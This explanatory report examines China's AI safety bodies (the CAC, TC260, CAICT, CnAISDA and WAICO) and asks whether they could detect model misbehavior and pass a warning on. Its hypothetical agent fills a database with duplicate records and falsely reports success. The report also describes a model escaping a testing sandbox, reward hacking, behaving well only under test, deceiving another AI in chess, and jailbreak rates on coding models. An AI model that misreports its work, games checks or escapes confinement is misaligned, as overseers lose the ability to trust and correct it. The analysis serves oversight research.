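# China's state-sanctioned AI safety research and evaluation: what it can detect and whom it can warn

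## What would it take to catch a misbehaving AI model in China, and who is involved?

China is one of the two countries that build the world's most capable AI systems, and in recent years it has also developed officially approved expertise on their risks. Institutes attached to ministries test models, a committee under the internet regulator drafts safety standards, and state laboratories study dangerous model behavior. Since February 2025, a network of such institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has represented China abroad. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA was set up to test frontier models itself.

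It is less clear whether these experts would notice a misbehaving model and whether their warning would reach anyone able and willing to act. China has no free press for a worried engineer to turn to. It also has few if any independent auditors, meaning evaluators that neither the developer nor the responsible ministry controls and that are allowed to publish what they find. A warning therefore has to go through the companies and the state.

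### Four steps from detection to action

Model misbehavior is conduct that a model's developer did not intend or permit, such as deceiving users or testers, gaming a score, or acting outside its assigned scope. Catching and stopping it takes four steps. First, someone must look for the behavior, and second, they must recognize and record it. Third, they must report it to someone with the power to stop, fix or restrict the model, which is called escalation. Fourth, the person who receives the report must act on it.

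A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail. A delivery company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to move 40,000 customer records into a new database. The transfer stops after 31,000 records. The agent adds duplicates to bring the total to 40,000 and reports success.

Nobody at the company checks the records, because the count is right. Some weeks later, a test engineer at the model's developer runs a similar task and compares the records themselves. She finds duplicates, which could be an ordinary software fault. Only the log of the agent's steps shows that it had registered the failure before it wrote the report. She has to read and keep the log, then repeat the task to learn how often this happens. She tells her manager, who has a launch in three weeks and good reason to call it a bug. If the manager passes the finding on, an official must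 understand it, have the legal power to intervene, and be willing to delay a product that other parts of the state want on the market.

Each step is another point at which a warning can be lost. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, a warning would get through every step about two times in five. In practice the steps are not independent, because people who expect no one to act on a warning have less reason to look for misbehavior.

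### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest available at the time. Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The agent with the duplicates is a much milder case, but the problem is related, because people cannot correct a system if they cannot trust its reports.

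An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions, makes the same distinction for safety evaluations, which it describes as establishing whether a system has dangerous capabilities, a propensity to use them, or both. Any capable model can write a false report, but the engineer needs to know when it does so unprompted, which a capability test doesn't measure.

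Reward hacking means raising a score in an unintended way instead of doing the task. If the developer trained the agent by rewarding correct record counts, padding the database with duplicates would be a clear example.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to confine a model during training or testing. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the limits of a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them. The Kimi incident happened in a British sandbox, but Wang's remarks show that at least one senior Chinese regulator is concerned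 about this kind of misbehavior.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Chinese developers favor this form of release much more than their leading American rivals do. It changes the fourth step because a regulator can order a company to withdraw an online service but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A warning about an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release.

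### What 安全 covers

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to a machine not causing accidental harm or to protection against enemies. Careful translators often write "safety/security".

Officials also use the word to cover political security, which means protecting the Party's hold on power from anything that might weaken it, including content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who observes that the Party's stock phrase about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable has historically referred more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems.

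Chinese AI tests and standards also combine safety with political censorship. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs an evaluation platform, FlagEval, whose "safety and values" category tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, discloses private information or "maliciously slanders the CCP". A draft national standard on training data, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, defines safety and security to include both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule. Another standard, which the regulator released in March 2025, lists 31 main risks. The research group China Media Project found that violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list.

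Observers disagree about how much this should count. China Media Project warns Western researchers not to assume that China means the same thing by AI safety as they do, since the Chinese definition puts the regime's political security first. In an Arabic-language opinion piece, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China"), Sacks accepts that censorship is central but objects to viewing China through state security alone. She points to a September 2026 report, linked to the internet regulator, that covers attacks on power and transport systems as well as catastrophic loss of control and could pass at first glance for an American or European memo.

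Separating binding rules from advice resolves much of this disagreement. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. Loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models are also real concerns, but they have appeared mostly in guidance, such as the voluntary framework that standards drafters revised in September 2025, and so have had little legal force so far.

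"Control" is similarly ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that 可控 ("controllable") may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's use of 失控 ("loss of control") specifically about AI seemed new to her, but she found it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about models pursuing the wrong aims.

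In the case of the engineer with the duplicates, the agent's false report contains no forbidden words, so a content filter would pass it. A high score for 安全 may be no evidence of whether a model lies about its work. But because of censorship, the Chinese state routinely examines models before their public release, which many governments don't do. Officials could in principle add other questions to that examination.

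### The ministries and their bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI services, and the country's chief online censor. It answers to the Party. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC houses the secretariat of the Party's top commission on cyberspace, which brings together the heads of the important Party and state bodies. China Media Project instead places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, but that link appears to be personal. Zhuang Rongwen, named as the CAC's director in Lingua Sinica's profile *Cyberspace Administration of China*, was at the same time a deputy head of that department. Companies need a CAC review before they offer generative AI to the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that if anyone in China were to block a model on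 safety grounds, it would probably be the CAC.

Two technical bodies work under the CAC. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns policy from above into standards that engineers can follow (China Media Project, 2024). CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, handles cyber incidents. It moved from the industry ministry to the CAC in 2018 (US-China Business Council, 2021).

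The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, it co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through subordinate organizations. The best known of these is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has tested AI products since 2018. CAICT also manages the industry's main AI alliance, so it convenes some of the companies whose products it tests.

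The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles law enforcement in AI regulation. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. According to Sacks, Chen also wrote that month of AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" and a direct threat to political and ideological security, the broadest sense of 安全.

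| Body | Answers to | Part it could play in the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | The Party's cyberspace commission | Receives warnings; can keep a service off the market |
| TC260 | The national standards administration, with guidance from the CAC | Sets out what testers should look for |
| CNCERT | CAC | Collects and passes on reports of cyber incidents |
| MIIT | The State Council (China's cabinet) | Receives findings from its institutes; can press companies to fix faults |
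| CAICT | MIIT | Looks for misbehavior and records it |
| Ministry of Public Security | The State Council and the Party's political-legal commission | Investigates when someone may have broken the law |
| Ministry of State Security | The State Council and the Party's political-legal commission | Acts on what it regards as a threat to the state |

The commerce and science ministries are also involved. On October 16, 2026, they proposed export controls on AI. According to Colville's summary in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exporting AI with strong offensive cyber capabilities, including a high success rate at escaping sandboxes. Enforcing that ban would require someone to measure how often a model escapes.

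### How official is "state-sanctioned"?

"State-sanctioned" is best understood as a scale, from work the state runs, to work it funds, to work it knowingly tolerates.

CAICT and CNCERT, which are part of the bureaucracy, are the most official of the organizations involved. The state laboratories come next, and they help build large models as well as study them. The city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Shanghai AI Lab supports the national industry and also does a good deal of safety testing. Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, has close links to the military.

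Universities are one step further from the government, but the Party still exercises extensive control over their administration, staffing and research priorities. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, for example, has close government ties. Its head, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, and its honorary chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

Private groups that the state permits, such as Concordia AI, are the furthest removed from it. Concordia is a safety and governance research group with a presence in Beijing and Singapore. Even these groups are not fully separate from the state. In 2024, for example, Concordia and CAICT jointly invited submissions on good practice in managing frontier risks.

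There is probably a trade-off along this scale between access to officials and freedom to choose and publish research. A CAICT researcher can easily reach a ministry but has little freedom to publish what the ministry would rather not see. A private researcher can choose topics more freely, but needs an invitation to be heard by officials and depends on the state's continued tolerance.

### From the 2023 rules to the 2024 plenum

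In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, issued China's first general rules for generative AI. The *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15. Article 4 opens with socialist core values and a list of banned content. Article 2 matters more for detection, because it exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so the rules don't cover a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory months before release.

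In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China attended and signed the closing declaration. Around the same time Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes (AISIs), government-backed bodies that study AI risks and, in some countries, test frontier models. China did not found one in 2023 or 2024.

In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the course of economic reform. It adopted its decision on July 18, and the text became public on July 21, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). In the official English version of the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the Party says it will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The word 安全 in the Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全监管制度,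 could equally be translated as "security".

That sentence appears in article 51, on public security, after passages on disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Article 40, on the governance of cyberspace, mentions generative AI separately, right after a line on managing online public opinion. On paper, then, the Party groups AI safety with hazards for which states keep inspectors and emergency plans, but treats generative AI as a content issue.

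The decision does not name a body to run the oversight system. Its reforms are due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, MIIT, both security ministries, the military and several others as having a stake. It finds that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk, and that Washington has a parallel problem. The engineer could plausibly send her log to the CAC or MIIT, or to the Ministry of State Security if the customer ran a power grid, but she would not know which of them was responsible for judging it.

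## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and what does it do?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and government think tanks that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. The British and American institutes test frontier models, while CnAISDA has so far mostly brought Chinese and foreign experts together. It still matters for catching a misbehaving model because several of its members run their own tests and some of its leading figures advise senior officials.

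### From scientists' concerns to a launch in Paris

Chinese technical experts have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues. In 2019, the former diplomat Fu Ying led work on AI principles that included safety and controllability. In 2021, a science ministry advisory body chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

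In 2023 these experts began to speak out with foreign colleagues. That May, several signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in founding the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading researchers. A month later, China sent a delegation of academics, led by a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Singer and colleagues argue that this gave well-connected Chinese experts a model to follow and a reason to want a counterpart.

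China still had no AI safety institute when the US Commerce Department convened an international network of them in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the network's ten initial members, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) leaves open whether the organizers had shut China out or Chinese officials had been too slow to set up an institute.

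Several groups in China were competing to be the country's AI safety institute (AISI). Institutes with similar names opened in Shanghai in July 2024 and in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. Also in September, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that listed a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of an AISI.

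CnAISDA launched under that same Chinese name on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan chaired the event and introduced the organization as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes. In *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2025) reported that more than 60 experts attended and that the event had over 140,000 online viewers.

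CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. Singer and colleagues suspect that the difference is deliberate, with safety emphasized to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network" (网络) instead of "association", which more accurately describes how CnAISDA works.

### Who belongs to it

The eight founding institutions fall into three groups:

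- **Universities and academic institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- **Bodies under the industry ministry (MIIT):** the think tank CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

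CCID stands out in the association because it had little previous connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the national semiconductor association, and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development alongside the safety researchers.

Tsinghua University is the center of the network. CnAISDA's published address and telephone number are at the university. Several of its best-known figures are also based there, and all of them hold other posts.

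| Person | Post held elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's AI school and director of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; adviser to the State Council |
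| Zhou Bowen | Director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Wei Kai | Expert at CAICT |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Institute of Automation; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is not a founding member |

Fu Ying's position at CnAISDA is informal. Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website, yet she announced the organization in Paris and in a newspaper article, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes her as its main public spokesperson. In her newspaper article, she defended open models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that openness helps people find problems. Openness plausibly helps detect faults that outsiders can reproduce, but it doesn't help with the fourth step, acting on the warning.

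### Speaking, convening and advising

CnAISDA mainly represents China to foreign institutes. At the Paris launch, its members presented a six-point document that gave the United Nations the central role in consultations on AI governance and safety institutes an active supporting role. They also wanted the world to stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to restrain dangerous models.

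One point in the document deals directly with warnings. Its English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Neither version specifies who would give or receive the warning.

CnAISDA's most visible activity is organizing meetings. In July 2025 it organized a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also put its name on an updated version of the voluntary safety commitments Chinese companies had first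 signed in 2024.

At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who runs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said that the institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement doesn't establish which department backs the network, although Singer and colleagues had already suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor.

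Its third function, advising the government, is the hardest to observe. Members appear to give advice through posts they already hold, such as Xue Lan's with the State Council, rather than through a formal CnAISDA procedure. Singer and colleagues expect most of its effect to come from the added standing that the launch gave these members and their institutions.

### What changed between 2025 and July 2026

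In a June 2025 Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues found no testing role for CnAISDA and reported that it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. A few months later, an AI Frontiers article said it had no staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. The article draws largely on an earlier paper by its own authors and closely follows the Carnegie study, so it is better read as an update than as independent confirmation.

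CnAISDA organized a closed-door meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation in Shanghai on July 18, 2026. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, reported more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

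The agenda was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke on safety benchmarking, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organization's safety capability is. Xue Lan discussed how to assess national AI capabilities.

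Member institutions did all of this work. The published account contains nothing on staff or funding. CnAISDA says it will continue to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which could mean hosting more talks, running a laboratory, or something in between. The participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should play, so that question was evidently still open. On this evidence, CnAISDA had become more interested in testing by mid-2026, but there was no visible sign that it was running tests itself.

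### How it compares with other safety institutes

CnAISDA is a network. Canada, France and India also divided the work of a safety institute among existing organizations, whereas Britain and the United States created new ones inside government. A network is quicker to set up, and Beijing did not have to choose among rival institutions. But the members keep their own test results and their own staff, who remain loyal to them.

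In the table, a dash marks a point on which Singer and colleagues, AI Frontiers and DigiChina give no information.

| Institute | Legal status | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | New government body | Over 100 full-time, with about £50 million a year | Tests through companies based in the country; how early is not stated | Has made test findings public |
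| United States | New government body, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 | — | Tests through companies based in the country; how early is not stated | — |
| Canada and France | Networks of existing organizations | — | — | — |
| CnAISDA | Network with government support; exact legal status unclear | No dedicated staff as of 2025 | No known access of its own | Unclear; members publish some of their own work |

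Detection depends most on access to the model, which evaluators need before release if the model is open-weight. Singer and colleagues write that British and American testing goes through the companies. CnAISDA has no known arrangement of this kind with Chinese developers, although two of its members, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build their own models and can presumably examine those before anyone else.

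In July 2026, the British institute reported weaknesses in the cybersecurity safeguards of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *AI Under Heaven—01* by the Australian security think tank ASPI. For CnAISDA to publish a comparable finding, its members would probably have to agree to embarrass a national champion, and two of them answer to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry. CnAISDA therefore could not count as an independent auditor even if it started testing.

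### A diplomatic front or a future tester?

There is a good case that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front. Its founders launched it at an international summit, three months after China had missed out on joining the international network. Its website is only in English, and its public voice is a retired diplomat. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports it mostly to take part in global discussions. When the Party called in 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test models, but AI Frontiers notes that CnAISDA is closer to a platform for engagement.

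CnAISDA does serve a diplomatic function, but it is uncertain how useful it is even for that. Singapore's government worked with the Beijing Academy on adversarial testing without going through a national network. The United States put the same academy on its trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage technical exchange.

The association could become a national tester, since its members already have the expertise it would need. CAICT runs a regular program of safety tests, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the 2026 round. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated models for several severe risks. Political demand may be growing too. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring,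 risk warning and emergency response. The association's role could also change over time, just as Britain's institute grew out of a temporary taskforce.

The two readings are compatible, since a body set up for diplomacy can take on other work, but the network's design makes that harder. To turn it into a tester, Beijing would have to give one member authority over the others or hire staff who answer to none of them, and it chose a coalition partly to avoid that decision. Until then, "diplomatic front with capable testers behind it" is the better description. If the engineer who found the duplicate customer records called CnAISDA, she would reach Tsinghua University. A sympathetic professor there might well pass her log to an official, but nothing known about CnAISDA suggests that it could demand access to the model or delay the launch.

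### Will the World AI Cooperation Organization displace it?

In July 2025, less than six months after CnAISDA's launch, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization. That September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. In that arrangement, the internet regulator would administer the rules at home, while the new organization would represent China and its allies abroad.

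Twenty-nine countries, including China, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by signing an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. WAICO has much more political backing than CnAISDA. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Xi Jinping presented the organization to the World AI Conference the next day.

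The two bodies do different work, however. WAICO's members are governments, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 as countries of the Global South, including Russia. Xi promised to help build AI capacity, and China offered 5,000 training places. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) notes that no major Western democracy joined. It also cites an academic comparison of WAICO with fifteen existing governance bodies, in which, unlike WAICO, none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the center of its agenda. WAICO's founding agreement lists safety among its aims, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports, but neither the British nor the American government is a member, so it is a poor place to compare test methods with their institutes.

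As of July 2026, WAICO had overshadowed CnAISDA but not replaced it. CnAISDA still claimed to represent China in dealings with foreign safety institutes, and British and American conference delegates attended its closed-door meeting two days after the WAICO signing.

CnAISDA may face stronger competition from two other channels. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) reports that Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI. If officials can raise a dangerous model with each other directly, they have less need for a network of academics to do it. The scientists' dialogues that Yao helped found in 2023 also continue, and participants met for the fifth time in April 2026, in London. CnAISDA has less authority than the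 officials and probably less freedom than the scientists. It could still be useful to both as a place where testers compare methods, if its members are willing to share what they find.

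## Who tests AI models for the Chinese government, and for what?

China has one compulsory safety test for generative AI, and it mainly measures whether a model produces forbidden content. Developers take it when they register a public service with the CAC. Other tests are voluntary, and CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT), runs the best documented ones. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its testing framework, but it does not appear to have published results on either yet.

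### Filing with the CAC

The CAC reviews public AI services through a registration procedure known as filing. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which could include any popular chatbot. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the assessment was first based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it and took effect on November 1, 2025.

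Companies probably find the new standard hard to ignore, even though the Standardization Administration of China classifies it as "recommended". They have to submit an assessment when they file, and the drafters wrote the standard to support filing.

On paper, the procedure has five steps:

1. The provider prepares its test material. This includes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, several banks of test questions, and classifiers, which are models that sort text by type of risk. It should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.
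2. It checks the training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items, and 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
3. It puts the test questions to the model and grades the answers.
4. It writes a report that marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. At least three responsible people sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the legal review. One person may fill two of these roles.
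5. It submits the report to the regulator with the filing.

The last two steps come from the 2024 document, which also lets a company hire an outside assessor. The 2025 standard describes the test methods in more detail but does not repeat the reporting rules. Neither explains what the CAC does with a report or whether officials question the model themselves.

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

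The list does not include deceiving testers, gaming a task or loss of control. In 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to create malware and biological or chemical weapons. However, TC260 specified no test to accompany this guidance, and the 2025 standard omits the guidance.

### How a deceptive model could pass

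Suppose the developer of the agent that padded the customer database files the agent as a public service, using the smallest question banks and samples the standard allows. The pass marks in this table come from the standard, and the agent's scores are invented.

| Check | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 900 free of listed risks | 962 |
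| Answers graded by software | Same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 900 free of listed risks | 948 |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 285 refused | 291 |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 15 refused | 8 |

The agent passes every check because testers never give it a database to move. They ask a question, read the answer and look for listed content. A false claim to have transferred 40,000 records might count as "false and harmful information", one of the eight political and social risks. But a tester can't tell that the claim is false without checking the records or the agent's log, which the standard does not require.

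Adding false reports about a model's own work to TC260's list of risks would not be enough. Suppose TC260 made them the thirty-second risk and required 50 questions on it, as it does for each political risk. A sample of 1,000 questions would include about 24 of them. An agent that lied in all 24 would lose 2.4 percentage points and still pass with almost 94 percent. The pass mark applies to the average over all the risks, which makes some sense for content moderation but much less for misbehavior, where a single false report can do serious damage. A useful test would need real tasks, access to logs and a separate pass mark for false reports.

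A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could also pass. The standard requires companies to monitor a service after launch, accept complaints and reassess the model after important updates. These measures would probably reveal forbidden content, but no one has to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

The rule in the standard that comes closest to addressing this problem requires providers to regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Assessors check that the provider has a detection method and has kept records. The standard doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark.

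The developer can also game the test. The standard suggests several ways to make a model safer, including building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It does not require the company to keep those questions separate from the ones in the final assessment, so a company could train the model on the same questions used to assess it.

CSET (2025), the Georgetown center that translated the standards, says it is unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow them in their rush to release new models. It adds that the standards body often publishes the full text of a new standard months late, so outsiders may not know what a model had to pass.

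Still, regulators could add tests of deception to the filing system, where named managers already have to sign for the results. They may be moving in that direction for agents. In July 2026, the standards administration added a mandatory standard on the safety of agent applications to its drafting plan, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

### CAICT's voluntary tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered content safety, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. It also included topics much more relevant to loss of control, such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. It is unclear how many models CAICT tested on those two topics or how they scored.

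The published results became much narrower in 2025. An update in May covered only hallucination, which is when a model presents invented information as fact. All 15 models that CAICT tested had hallucination rates above 10 percent, and the rates varied widely. These results are useful to anyone who relies on a chatbot, but hallucination is different from deception. A model that hallucinates a court case may have no information that contradicts it, while the agent in the hypothetical case had registered its own failure before it reported success.

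CAICT's tests of coding models were more ambitious. ChinAI lists 15 open-source models in the sample, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to turn text into code, rewrite code and explain code. They looked for ordinary faults, such as code that didn't work, and checked whether the models would help with cyberattacks. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

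Some of the detailed results, which the Concordia AI newsletter AI Safety in China reported in late 2025, were poor:

- Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.
- When testers asked for a malicious rewrite of existing code, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

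These figures show that widely available Chinese models could help unskilled attackers, which is a frontier risk. They are weaker evidence about misbehavior, because in each case a person asked for something harmful and the model complied or refused. The coding tests did not measure whether a model would do something harmful or dishonest without being asked.

Another CAICT test came close to producing the kind of evidence the engineer needs. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the written reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. ChinAI reports that 6 percent of the reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. The testers chose to look for sensitive content, but they could use the same access to the model's reasoning to look for plans to mislead a user.

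CAICT is aware that AI models can deceive. One of its 2025 reports mentions a chess game in which a DeepSeek model persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. But a regulator can't infer from one game how often the model would mislead someone in ordinary work.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control so low

In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that helps explain these choices. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. According to AI Safety in China, the report gives top priority to severe and likely risks that current systems already show, without naming examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but less severe.

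CAICT ranks loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence as a "medium-low" priority. It considers the potential harm very high, but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT also says that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

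The coding results showed that models were already helping with attacks, so a laboratory that can test only a few things should probably start there.

The estimate of likelihood is the weak point. CAICT's published tests in 2025 covered hallucination and coding, so they offered little evidence on how often models deceive people or escape their limits. If testers give a risk low priority because it seems unlikely and don't test for it, they won't find the evidence that might change their minds. The estimate may also have quickly become outdated. Nine months after the report, Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British testing sandbox. The incident was a reason to reassess how unlikely a loss of control is, though it was not one in the full sense.

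The ranking also combines loss of control over a future superhuman system, which may well be remote, with the present-day problem of agents that falsely report completing a task. Testers could study false reports with today's models, and that work should not have to wait until artificial general intelligence seems close.

### Benchmark 2.0 and the 2026 rounds

On February 10, 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, the benchmark's largest revision so far. It kept the three original categories and added three. *AI Safety in China* describes the new categories and notes that CAICT had not made clear when it would test and report on all of them.

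| Category | Added in 2026? | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Content, adversarial and application safety | No | Several rounds since 2024, including hallucination and coding models |
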